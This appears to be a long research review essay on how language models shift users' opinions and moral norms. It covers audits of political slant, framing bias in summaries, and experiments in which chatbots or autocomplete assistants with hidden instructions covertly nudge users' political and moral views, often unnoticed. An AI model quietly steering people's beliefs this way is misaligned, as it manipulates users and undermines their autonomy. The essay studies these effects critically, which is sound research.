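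A more fundamental objection is that no adviser can avoid norms. Anyone who answers "What should I do?" must assume something about what matters, and even listing facts requires choosing which to include. Peterson found that reticence does not solve the problem. A model that never praises or criticises cannot reflect people's moral judgements, yet no clear line separates the moral questions on which users need a response from the political ones on which a developer may want the model to stay silent. When a user wrote that she was overwhelmed and was "just gonna be a feminist", Claude 3 Sonnet disclaimed any strong opinion on feminism, but then recommended meditation or counselling and advised against rash decisions, as if feminism were a symptom of stress.

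Whether neutrality is possible depends partly on what it means. If it means expressing no evaluation, it is very hard to achieve, because the choice of words and facts can convey one. If it means leaving the user no more inclined to one choice than before, nobody can guarantee it, because the man with the ageing father might decide on the price of assisted living alone. A more modest meaning is equal treatment, in which the answer stays the same when only an irrelevant detail changes. Auditors can test this by swapping two candidates' names or the words "existing" and "new", and developers' neutrality tests often use similar swaps.

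But equal treatment requires deciding which details are irrelevant. Most of Peterson's models were biased against right-leaning outlets if a news outlet's reliability should make no difference to praise, but most were not if it should. More data would not settle whether reliability should matter.

Averaging over many opinions does not avoid the choice either. In DUB's *AI as a climate ally?*, Broersen argues that models can be more reliable than individual humans because training on enormous amounts of text smooths out extreme views. The article also includes the reply that a model reproduces the biases of its text. An average can only be as neutral as the texts behind it. For example, a model trained entirely on advice columns from 1950 would express what counted as moderate views on a wife's duties in 1950.

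Given this objection, I think it is unreasonable to demand answers without norms. But a chatbot can still state its norms, and it doesn't have to give everyone the same ones. It could tell the man that families disagree about what a son owes his father, and then set out both answers. That reply would be longer and less decisive. It would still assume that the decision is his to make, which some families would dispute, but he could see that assumption and reject it.

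## Experiments with models that were not asked to persuade

The audits show that models lean, but not whether users change their minds as a result. Researchers can test this by giving some people ordinary model output, written without any instruction to persuade, and comparing their opinions with those of people who received something else. Few have done so. Most experiments on AI and opinion use text designed to persuade.

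An early study of this kind, *Hidden persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), examined models' political leaning and its influence on voters. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) cites that study for the idea that seemingly neutral text may influence opinion through nuance and emphasis, and tests the idea on history, a subject that people increasingly look up with AI tools.

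### Two summaries of American history

The 1,912 participants, sampled to resemble the US population on several characteristics, each read about two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a series of student protests in 1968, in which the Third World Liberation Front demanded courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. The protests led to the first ethnic studies departments.

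The researchers randomly assigned participants to read Wikipedia's summaries of the two events or one of three versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, they told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it political opinions taken from survey data. All versions were factually accurate. After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across both events.

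| Version read | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's *d* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The default version had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal one, and about the same effect as the deliberately conservative one, but in the opposite direction. Shu and colleagues describe the move from 3.47 to 3.57 as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound larger than it is. The average would rise by the same amount if one reader in ten answered one point further to the left and nobody else changed.

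This is still good evidence that a slant in accurate text can change what people say. Asking whether strikes are appropriate also comes close to measuring a norm, but the study did not report what readers thought other people approve of, which matters most in Bicchieri's account.

In the comparison with Wikipedia, no group read about something unrelated, so GPT-4o's version may have moved readers to the left, or Wikipedia's may have moved them to the right. The study also covers only two events and one model, now an old one, and it measured opinions straight after reading, so it cannot show how long the effect lasts. In further tests, GPT-4o's default summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, also had a liberal framing. This framing persisted when the researchers dropped the instruction to act as a historian. The opinion experiment did not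 include these additional events.

### No effect in any group taken alone

When Shu and colleagues divided the readers by political ideology, the default version had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives. A Bayesian analysis, which can measure evidence for the absence of an effect, found moderate evidence of this in each group. The liberal version moved all three groups by 0.18 to 0.21 points. The conservative version significantly moved only conservatives, by 0.17 points.

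These results seem to contradict the overall finding, since a text cannot move the average reader without moving some readers. The number of readers probably explains much of the puzzle. A difference of 0.10 with a *d* of 0.14 implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.71. If a quarter of the participants, or 478 people, read each version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is

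0.71 × √(2/478) ≈ 0.046

The 95% confidence interval for the default effect then runs from about 0.01 to 0.19. If each political group made up a third of the readers, the standard error within a group would be about 0.08. A true effect of 0.10 would reach significance in a given group only about a quarter of the time, and an effect of 0.19 about two thirds of the time. The three null results are therefore weak evidence against a small effect on everybody. But the interval for the whole sample barely excludes zero, so the overall effect needs replication too.

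### Summaries that change the tone

Wikipedia's text and GPT-4o's differ in many ways at once, but when a model summarises a document, researchers can compare the summary with its source and see what changed. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) examines summaries by four small or older models of 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the two labels differed in 21.86% of cases.

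In one review, a customer called a tablet fun and useful for the price and still enjoyed it most of the time, but was returning it because it had too little storage. The review was labeled neutral. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary kept one clause of praise, and the rest covered faults and the return. The summary was labeled negative. The customer had made all of these complaints, so the summary showed framing bias without stating anything false.

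Such changes need not favour one side. GPT-3.5-turbo changed the label of 16.0% of the Amazon reviews, making 7.9% more favourable and 8.1% less. It moved 11.3% of the reviews to neutral and only 3.1% away from it, so the average tone stayed almost the same but the reviews became less varied. The narrowing was slight in the news interviews, where 13.1% moved to neutral and 11.5% moved away from it. Some of these changes may be errors by the labelling model, since a mixed review could get either of two labels.

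Alessa and colleagues found that telling Llama 3 8B to be an unbiased summariser and not to alter the sentiment hardly helped. The share of changed labels fell from 21.9% to 21.0% for interviews and rose from 14.5% to 15.2% for reviews.

At that stage the team had assumed that changes in framing affect readers, but had not tested it. The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), added the finding that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. The set of models had also changed, and UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* lists Google's Gemma 3 27B among them.

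The reason summaries would encourage people to buy is unclear. In the earlier version, the most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral, which should discourage buyers. One possible explanation is that models sometimes give too much weight to the beginning of a text, which the published version found in 10.12% of cases. If a review opens with praise and ends with complaints, a summary that favors the opening would make the product look better. Readers may also find a short text more convincing than a rambling one. Few people have firm convictions about headphones, so they may be easier to sway about a purchase than about a son's duties to his father.

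### Asking a chatbot about a policy

In the first version of their paper, Aldahoul and colleagues, whose audit of political positions appeared earlier, tested a chatbot, which people can question in a way they can't question a summary. They recruited 1,500 people online and asked each four policy questions, on gun control, immigration, healthcare and the police. For each question, they randomly decided whether to provide the chatbot, which offered to explain the proposal, list pros and cons, debate the question or say who supported it. Participants who got the chatbot had to spend at least three minutes on the question. About two thirds of their messages asked for information, and only 3.5% asked for the chatbot's own position.

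For each topic, the researchers picked a model with extreme views on it. They used GPT-4o, whose answers favoured banning assault rifles, for gun control, and the very small Llama 3.2 1B, whose answers favoured halving legal immigration, for immigration. Participants who used the chatbot were 5 percentage points more likely to give the same answers as the model to the survey questions, although they had not seen its answers. The effect was 7 points for immigration and 8 for the police. If the public is evenly split, a shift of 5 points corresponds to a *d* of about 0.13, close to the 0.14 for the history summaries.

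The researchers found no significant difference in influence by interest in politics, news consumption or experience with language models, although they had expected less influence on people who knew more about politics. The finding matters because an effect limited to people who pay little attention to an issue would probably be less important for public norms.

The researchers chose models with extreme positions, so a typical model might have less influence. Participants also spent a median of 225 seconds on a question with the chatbot and 16 seconds without it, so some may have changed their answers because they thought for longer. This would look like persuasion if further thought happened to lead towards the model's answer. Longer thought is less likely to explain the whole effect, since the models were liberal on some topics and conservative on others.

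### Six models and 65 proposals

For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each person one of 12 topics, covering 65 policy proposals in total, and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest, who formed the comparison group, talked to it about travel. In the policy conversations, the researchers' only standing instruction to the model was not to reveal its name or company. They also supplied an opening message, which users could edit, asking the model to be a discussion partner and help the user explore their own views. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

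Afterwards, about 44% of these participants said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on questions about American politics and 1.30 on questions about chatbots. These figures ignore direction, so moves up and down do not cancel out. They also include ordinary variation, since people rarely give exactly the same answer to a question twice. The figures therefore do not estimate the mean shift, although the changes were significantly larger than in the travel group.

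Hewitt and colleagues compared the direction of the opinion shifts with results from deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Four such polls from 2019 to 2023, with between 393 and 962 American participants, had already covered the same 65 proposals. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models. The association was statistically significant for American politics (p = 0.02) and for chatbot policy (p = 0.01). It did not appear in the travel group, so talking to a chatbot about an unrelated topic was not enough to produce it.

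The models reproduced only some of the effects of a deliberative poll. The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls, but after conversations with the models it rose by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. The rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but widened by 0.03 points after the conversations, a change that could easily be due to chance. The conversations may therefore have moved average opinion without making people more alike. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

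Participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities, but the researchers found no clear difference between the six models' effects. This fits the audits, in which rival models leaned the same way. However, the policy conversations were divided among six models and 12 topics, with only about 43 people for each combination, so the study could have missed a modest difference between models.

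### What a deliberative standard can justify

People disagree about which way opinions should move, so a developer could not simply check whether a model moves them the right way. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people may still agree on a fair procedure for changing minds. If conversations with a model change opinions much as informed discussion does, that is some reason to think the model's influence is benign, and if they do not, someone should investigate why.

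This is a sensible use of the polls, but a match proves rather little. The correlation would have been perfect even if the models had moved opinion three times as far as deliberation on every proposal, because correlation does not measure the size of a shift. It also does not show how opinion changed. As Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, flattery or a selective list of facts might lead people to the same views as an open argument.

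They also concede that deliberative polls are not free of bias, since somebody has to choose the briefing material and the experts. If the models learned from the same mainstream sources that the organisers consulted, both would tend to move people the same way, and the match could reflect a shared slant. Half of the topics also concern how chatbots should behave, and a company might gain from moving its users' opinions on these.

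A mismatch is also hard to interpret. A model might give users relevant information that the poll's participants never received, and training it to match the poll would then make it worse. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise against using the benchmark as a training target. They also left out issues such as immigration, on which the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

The standard also has a gap on contingent norms, since the 12 topics include taxes, energy and voting but not what relatives or neighbours owe one another. Deliberative polls could cover such questions, but a shift in one country's poll would not show that a model should move people in other countries the same way. The method is rooted in Western liberal democracy, and all the participants in this test were American.

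### A debate in which the model gave way

*Beyond One-Way Influence*, a study by Jiang, Guo and colleagues for the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, reports that participants' opinions barely changed. The researchers assigned each of 266 Americans one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Two groups debated GPT-4o for at least ten minutes, and for one of them, the model had details of each participant's background and opinions. A control group read a statement against their own view and could search the web.

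This experiment only partly tests ordinary output, because the researchers instructed GPT-4o to begin by opposing whatever the participant believed. On a five-point scale, participants' answers changed by an average of 0.87 points after the standard debate, 0.93 after the personalised one and 0.75 in the control group. Neither debate changed answers significantly more than the written statement did.

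The model's position moved more than the participants' did. When the researchers asked it to rate its own agreement with the motion after the conversation, its rating had shifted by 1.19 points in the standard debates and 1.48 in the personalised ones. On average, it ended nearer to neutral but not on the participant's side. In 89 of the 166 debates, the two positions came closer mainly because the model moved, and in 36 mainly because the person did. Participants noticed much less of this convergence than the researchers measured. The model had been instructed to disagree, so its movement may partly reflect how well that instruction holds up over a long conversation. A model without the instruction might have moved less because it started closer to the participant.

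### Why the results differ

| Study | What participants did | What the comparison group did | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shu and colleagues | Read GPT-4o's default summaries | Read Wikipedia | Average opinion 0.10 points more liberal (scale of 1 to 5) |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Asked a chatbot about a policy | Answered without a chatbot | 5 percentage points more agreement with the model |
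| Hewitt and colleagues | Discussed a policy with a chatbot | Discussed travel with a chatbot | Changes similar in direction to deliberative polls |
| Jiang, Guo and colleagues | Debated a chatbot told to oppose them | Read an opposing statement | No significant extra change |

The studies conflict less than they appear to. In the standard debates, the estimated extra change was 0.12 points with a standard error of 0.17, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.46. The debate experiment was too small to rule out an effect as large as the one in the history study. It also counted change in either direction, so moving away from the model's position scored the same as moving towards it.

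Conversing with a chatbot may still affect people differently from reading a fixed summary, because a user can question the chatbot, supply arguments and draw it towards their own view. GPT-4o backed away from its position in the debates, which suggests that a slant could weaken during a conversation. But the participants who asked chatbots about policies were mostly looking for information, and may have given the models less reason to change position. These participants' answers still shifted towards the models' positions.

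Familiarity is another plausible explanation. Few Americans are likely to know much about a strike in 1919, so the summary may have been almost everything a participant knew about it. Jiang, Guo and colleagues deliberately chose topics that people often meet in daily life, so their participants probably had arguments ready. But gun control and immigration are familiar topics too, and chatbots influenced answers about policies on both. None of the studies varied only familiarity, so its effect is unknown.

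The comparison group makes a more definite difference. Suppose an argument changes people's views by the same amount whether they read it on paper or get it from a chatbot. Comparing the chatbot with no argument will show an effect, and comparing it with the same argument on paper will show none. Both results would be correct, but the first applies to someone who would otherwise have consulted nobody, and the second to someone who would have read an article instead.

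The earlier arithmetic implies that a chatbot that persuades no better than an article can still shift a population if it gives everyone the same slant. The debate experiment could not have detected this kind of influence because it set the model against each participant's own view, so it pushed supporters and opponents of a motion in opposite directions.

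## Experiments with models set to take a side

Experiments that set a model to take a side can show how far a slanted model moves people and how long the change lasts, but not what an ordinary model does. In the study by Shu and colleagues, for example, the deliberately liberal summaries moved readers twice as far as the default ones.

### Suggestions that appear while people write

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested a continuation whenever they paused, and they could accept it word by word with the tab key. In one group, the model had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society, and in the other, that it is bad.

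The assistant changed what people wrote more than what they said they believed. Based on independent judges' labels of the sentences, the average opinion in the posts moved towards the model's side (*d* = 0.5). In a survey after the writing task, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (*d* = 0.19). Anyone who judged people's opinions from the posts alone would have estimated a change more than twice as large as the one in the survey.

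Participants earned $1.50 for the task, so some may have accepted suggestions to finish sooner. Those who wrote for less than 160 seconds did follow the model more closely. But the posts of people who took four to six minutes still shifted toward the model's side (*d* = 0.34), and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text. Only about 14% of participants mentioned that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions.

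Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who probably already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed. These results support the last of the six links, that users see a model's tendencies as neutral, and suggest that people are least likely to notice a slant that matches their own views.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with 2,582 participants across two experiments. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. If a participant began with "In my view", the assistant might suggest adding that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly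 shape views on social issues* reports that, on a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw such suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position than people who did not. About three quarters of the participants with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

Half a point is about five times the shift that GPT-4o's default history summaries produced. The gap is probably smaller in standardised terms, because answers to a single question vary more than averages over several questions. For example, if individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, half a point would be a *d* of about 0.38.

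The shift also appeared among participants who accepted none of the suggestions. Because these participants chose to accept none, random assignment no longer guarantees that they resemble the group that wrote alone. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, so those who accepted none had probably started further from the model's position than the average participant. This probably makes the effect look smaller than it is.

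Reading new arguments does not fully explain the effect either. Williams-Ceci and colleagues showed some participants similar suggestions as static text, which had less influence than the autocomplete. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that people who write with AI shift from recalling ideas to evaluating and elaborating on what the AI presents. Even a writer who rejects a suggested sentence about cruel punishment has spent that moment thinking about cruelty instead of, say, the victim's family.

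Naaman told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to change the outcome of an election. That figure describes how close elections can be and is not an estimate of how many votes autocomplete would change. The experiments surveyed participants' attitudes after the task and did not measure how anyone voted.

### Five minutes about right and wrong

People may hold on to moral judgements more firmly than to opinions about school tests. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested this with 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. In each round, participants rated from 1 to 9 how immoral an event was, such as a father requiring his son to become an airline pilot like him. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the event again. Half of the conversations were about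 the event, and the other half were about something neutral, such as cats and dogs. In the moral conversations, the chatbot had hidden instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5.

Of the people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions, 26 have complete data. Their low ratings rose from an average of 3.19 to 4.44, and their high ratings fell from 7.49 to 7.10. Two weeks later, the averages were 4.67 and 6.97. Average ratings in the neutral rounds hardly changed.

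The abstract gives effect sizes of 0.735 to 1.576 straight after the conversations and 1.038 to 2.069 two weeks later. These figures look wrong. Dividing the rise of 1.25 points by the average of the two standard deviations (0.90 and 1.63) gives a *d* of about 1.0, not 1.576. The same calculation for the fall of 0.39 points gives about 0.45, not 0.735. The published figures seem to be the standard deviations of people's changes. If 1.576 is such a standard deviation, the test statistic for the rise is

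t = 1.25/(1.576/√26) ≈ 4.0

which fits the reported *p*-value of 0.001. If 1.576 were the average change divided by its standard deviation, *t* would be about 8 and the *p*-value far smaller. The reported growth over two weeks may then mean mainly that people's changes had become more varied. The averages did move slightly further, but not significantly.

A more serious weakness of the design is that the chatbot almost always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people rate something twice, a pattern called regression to the mean. A few minutes' thought might also moderate them, whatever the chatbot's slant. Teng and colleagues checked for regression by comparing the discussed events with undiscussed ones that had also started above or below 5. The immediate shifts remained, although the one towards leniency was only just significant (p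 = 0.045). By the follow-up, ratings of the undiscussed events that had started high had dropped too, while ratings of the discussed ones had not changed significantly. Teng and colleagues treat this as evidence of persistence, but it means that the gap between the two had narrowed.

Participants may also have guessed the study's aim, since they rated an event, discussed it and immediately rated it again. They found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that people were unaware of the influence. This is weak evidence, because a person can like a chatbot and still see what it is arguing for. Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, which is closer to the sanctions that uphold a norm, but these ratings changed little and inconsistently.

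### Two chatbots with opposite principles

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong because they break moral rules, even if they do good. The other reasoned from utilitarianism, which favours whatever produces the most well-being overall. The 124 participants first answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed them with one of the two chatbots and answered them again. Two weeks after that, they answered them alone again.

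In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten it does not, and both principles reject it. A method that the psychologists Conway and Gawronski published in 2013 uses this difference to give each person a utilitarian score *U* and a deontological score *D*:

U = P(reject | no conflict) − P(reject | conflict)

D = P(reject | conflict)/(1 − U)

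Someone who rejects the harmful act in 9 of the 10 dilemmas without a conflict and 6 of the 10 with one has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of about 0.86 (0.6/0.7). The two scores can change independently, so a chatbot can make people more utilitarian without making them less attached to rules.

Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by a *d* of 0.90 in deontological scores and 0.98 in utilitarian scores. After two weeks, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. These declines, of about 41% and 26%, are larger than the "only slight decay" that Lyu and colleagues describe.

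Everyone in that experiment talked to a chatbot, but a second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group that answered alone. Compared with that group, people who talked to the deontological chatbot had much higher deontological scores (d = 0.77), and those who talked to the utilitarian one had much higher utilitarian scores (d = 0.67).

The participants in the second experiment also rated 11 proposed policies that they had not discussed with the chatbot. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological chatbot, by strengthening people's attachment to rules, made them less willing to vote for all 11, by 0.22 to 0.50 points on a seven-point scale. The list included abortion rights and a ban on most private gun ownership, but also the death penalty and the torture of terrorists, so an auditor who looked only for a shift to the left or right could have missed the pattern. All the policies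 were new, and Lyu and colleagues had predicted that people who think in terms of rules would avoid responsibility for a change that might do wrong. If so, a moral slant could strengthen the preference for existing policies that Wynes and colleagues found in chatbots' advice.

The policy estimates are less reliable than the shifts in moral scores. Each estimate is the chatbot's effect on moral inclinations multiplied by the association between those inclinations and policy views. Random assignment supports a causal reading of the effect, but the association could have other causes. Religion, for instance, might lead people both to give more rule-based answers and to oppose abortion. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effect on views about any of the policies.

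### Advice without reasons

The moral discussions combined a recommendation with arguments for it, so it is unclear which of the two changed people's minds. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) separated them in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In one of their dilemmas, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that it would sell for $300 online. This case is closer to a contingent norm than most moral dilemmas are, because families may disagree about how binding an informal promise between relatives is.

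In the first study, 189 people in Britain read advice that GPT-4o had written. Half were told that a philosopher had written it. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the chatbot, but the advice was equally persuasive under either name. In the second study, with 490 people, some participants first met a chatbot that gave useless advice, such as holding daily interpretive dance sessions to fix a group project. Its later recommendation about a dilemma was as persuasive as one from a chatbot that had given sensible advice throughout.

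The third study had 663 participants, and the chatbot always recommended the selfish option. One group read plausible reasons for it. A second read the recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma. A third read absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated. On a 100-point scale, the recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option. Plausible reasons did not move them significantly further, and absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way.

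Reasons may still have helped a little. The first two groups moved by 8.4 points on average, so if they were equally large, the group with plausible reasons moved by about 10. The study was too small to reliably detect a true advantage of 3 points, which would be a *d* of only about 0.09.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to such advice if it seems good enough. This matters for default output because an answer can make one choice seem normal without giving reasons for it, as the independence answer about the ageing father did. However, participants answered the same question before and after the recommendation, so some may have changed their answers because they thought the researchers expected it.

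### Political persuasion and a partisan warning

In political experiments, researchers often explicitly tell the model to persuade. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told GPT-4.1 to persuade people while remaining truthful. Each of their 2,144 American participants held a belief that mainstream academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. After three rounds of conversation, agreement with the belief had fallen by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale (0.84 standard deviations) among participants who had received no warning about the model.

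This figure probably exaggerates the chatbot's effect. Every participant had a conversation, so there was no comparison group without one. DiGiuseppe and Robison also selected people who agreed with the misconception, and some of them would probably have agreed less when asked again, even without a conversation.

Their main comparison avoids this problem because they randomly assigned the warnings. Before the conversation, one group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the opposing party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. This group's agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28% less than the 1.20 points without a warning. The warning may have reduced persuasion by more than 28%. If 0.20 of the 1.20 points would have occurred without any persuasion, the warning removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.00, or 34%. The warned participants also wrote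 more and argued more with the chatbot.

The result suggests that a model persuades better when users do not see it as a political opponent. But most of the effect remained even with a warning designed to provoke distrust, so a model can change minds without seeming neutral.

### Why warnings sometimes fail

In the autocomplete experiments, by contrast, warning people about the assistant's bias did not reduce the shift, whether the warning came before or after they wrote. Science News reports that a disclaimer like ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes did not reduce the shift either.

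The content of the warning may explain part of the difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison told another group only that models can be biased and that AI companies try to correct this. That group changed its views significantly more than the groups who read that the bias favoured the opposing party. Users who read a partisan warning learn which way the bias runs and have a motive to resist it, whereas a general notice gives them little idea of what to resist. The task may also matter, because people can argue with a chatbot's message, but an autocomplete suggestion arrives while they are still working out what they think.

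Warnings may also work better when a question has a right answer. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants classified tissue samples with recommendations from a biased AI and then without them. A warning about possible errors made people less likely to adopt the bias. Someone who doubts a recommendation about a tissue sample can look at the sample again, but the man with the ageing father has nothing comparable to check. A warning that the chatbot's answer favours independence over family duty might help him, but none of these experiments tested one like it.

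### How long the effects last

The two-week results from Lyu and colleagues give a rough value for the retention rate *r* in the earlier arithmetic. About 59% of the difference in deontological scores survived two weeks, as did 74% of the difference in utilitarian scores. If people kept forgetting at the same rate, about 35% and 55% would survive for a month. The effect of a push repeated every month would eventually build up to between 1.5 and 2.2 times its initial size, far less than the tenfold build-up at nine-tenths retention.

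Even these values may be too high for ordinary use, because participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time and may have remembered what they had decided with the chatbot. But forgetting may slow down after the first weeks, in which case more of the shift would remain.

Changes in factual beliefs seem to last longer. Landes and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, and the reduction had not changed significantly two months later. A person who has learned that a claim is false can keep disbelieving it without anyone's agreement, but a norm depends on what other people expect. A daughter whose view of family duty has shifted may meet relatives every week who hold the old one. Teng and colleagues cite earlier research in which conformity to other people's opinions lasted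 no more than three days, though they suggest that a chatbot's influence may last longer because it can tailor its arguments.

### Why everyday effects are probably smaller

| Study | Design | Sample | Size of shift | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Autocomplete for or against social media | 1,506 | *d* of about 0.2 in the survey | Same session |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Autocomplete on social issues | 2,582 | Almost 0.5 points (scale of 1 to 5) | After the task |
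| Teng and colleagues | Chatbot told to change moral ratings | 53, of whom 47 returned | *d* of about 0.45 and 1.0, recalculated | Same session; similar after two weeks |
| Lyu and colleagues | Two chatbots with opposed principles | 124 | *d* of 0.90 and 0.98, then 0.53 and 0.73 | Same session, then two weeks |
| Landes and colleagues | Selfish advice without reasons | 663 in three groups | About 7 points out of 100 (*d* of about 0.2) | Same session |
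| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Chatbot told to correct an economic belief | 2,144 in four groups | 0.84 standard deviations, with no untreated group | Same session |

These effects are partly due to the models' instructions. The first version of Jakesch and colleagues' assistant tended to follow participants who argued strongly for the other side, so they had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence to keep the model on its assigned side. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction and would more often help people say what they already think, much as GPT-4o gave way in the debates with participants.

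The attention people give a chatbot also matters. In the first experiment by Lyu and colleagues, 124 people had 6,106 exchanges with the chatbots, or about 49 each, all on moral dilemmas. Someone who asks a chatbot about an awkward promise to an uncle may skim half of one answer and move on. But shorter contact does not always mean less influence. In the social media experiment, the quickest writers followed the assistant most.

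Payment may explain that exception. Paid participants gain by finishing quickly, and they face no consequences if they adopt a poor opinion about a stranger's laptop. Someone who will see the uncle at the next family dinner has more reason to think carefully. Paid participants also have to answer the researchers' questions, usually within minutes, while the suggestion is still fresh.

Finally, the researchers chose cases in which they expected people's views to shift. Jakesch and colleagues looked for a topic on which views were not too firmly held, and Teng and colleagues looked for events that people judged moderately immoral. Landes and colleagues used only two of their six dilemmas in later studies. They dropped three that had shown no significant effect and a fourth whose effect was so weak that testing it would have cost too much. The average effect over all the questions people ask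 is therefore likely to be smaller than the effects found in these studies.

Other differences suggest that the effect could be larger in ordinary use. Users often ask chatbots about unsettled questions involving people they know, and they may return to the same question many times. A participant who has just read about a stranger's laptop has no such need for an answer. None of these experiments followed anyone through months of ordinary use.

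## Do people who use the same model become more alike?

Most of the experiments on persuasion compared averages, which cannot show whether people became more alike. To test that, researchers have to measure how much people differ from one another with and without a shared model. They have often done this for people's writing but rarely for their beliefs.

### Measuring variety

For opinions on a numerical scale, the usual measure is the standard deviation, and it takes large samples to detect a small change in it. Suppose *n* people use a model, another *n* do not, and opinions follow a bell curve. The ratio of the two groups' standard deviations then has a standard error of about 1/√n. To detect a 5% fall four times out of five, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, so each group needs

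n ≈ (2.8/0.05)² ≈ 3,100 people

Measuring the same people before and after usually requires fewer.

For texts, researchers compare embeddings, the lists of numbers representing meaning that appeared in the audits. They calculate the cosine similarity of two lists:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …)/(|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in *a*. Identical lists score 1, and the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. A high average similarity between people's texts means low variety, but *More Is Not More* (2026) warns that the distance between embeddings can reflect differences in framing or supporting detail as well as in opinion. Two letters refusing to see a mother, one curt and one full of memories, might be further apart than two polite letters that reach opposite decisions.

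People's texts can become more alike even when their beliefs do not, because part of the text comes from the AI. In the model of writing by Thejaswi and colleagues, styles converge although nobody's preferences change. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the AI assistant shifted people's posts more than their beliefs. Beliefs can also converge while texts do not, since two people whom a chatbot has persuaded of the same thing may each put it in their own words.

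### Stories and essays

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. One group wrote alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Stories by writers who could ask for up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people who wrote alone.

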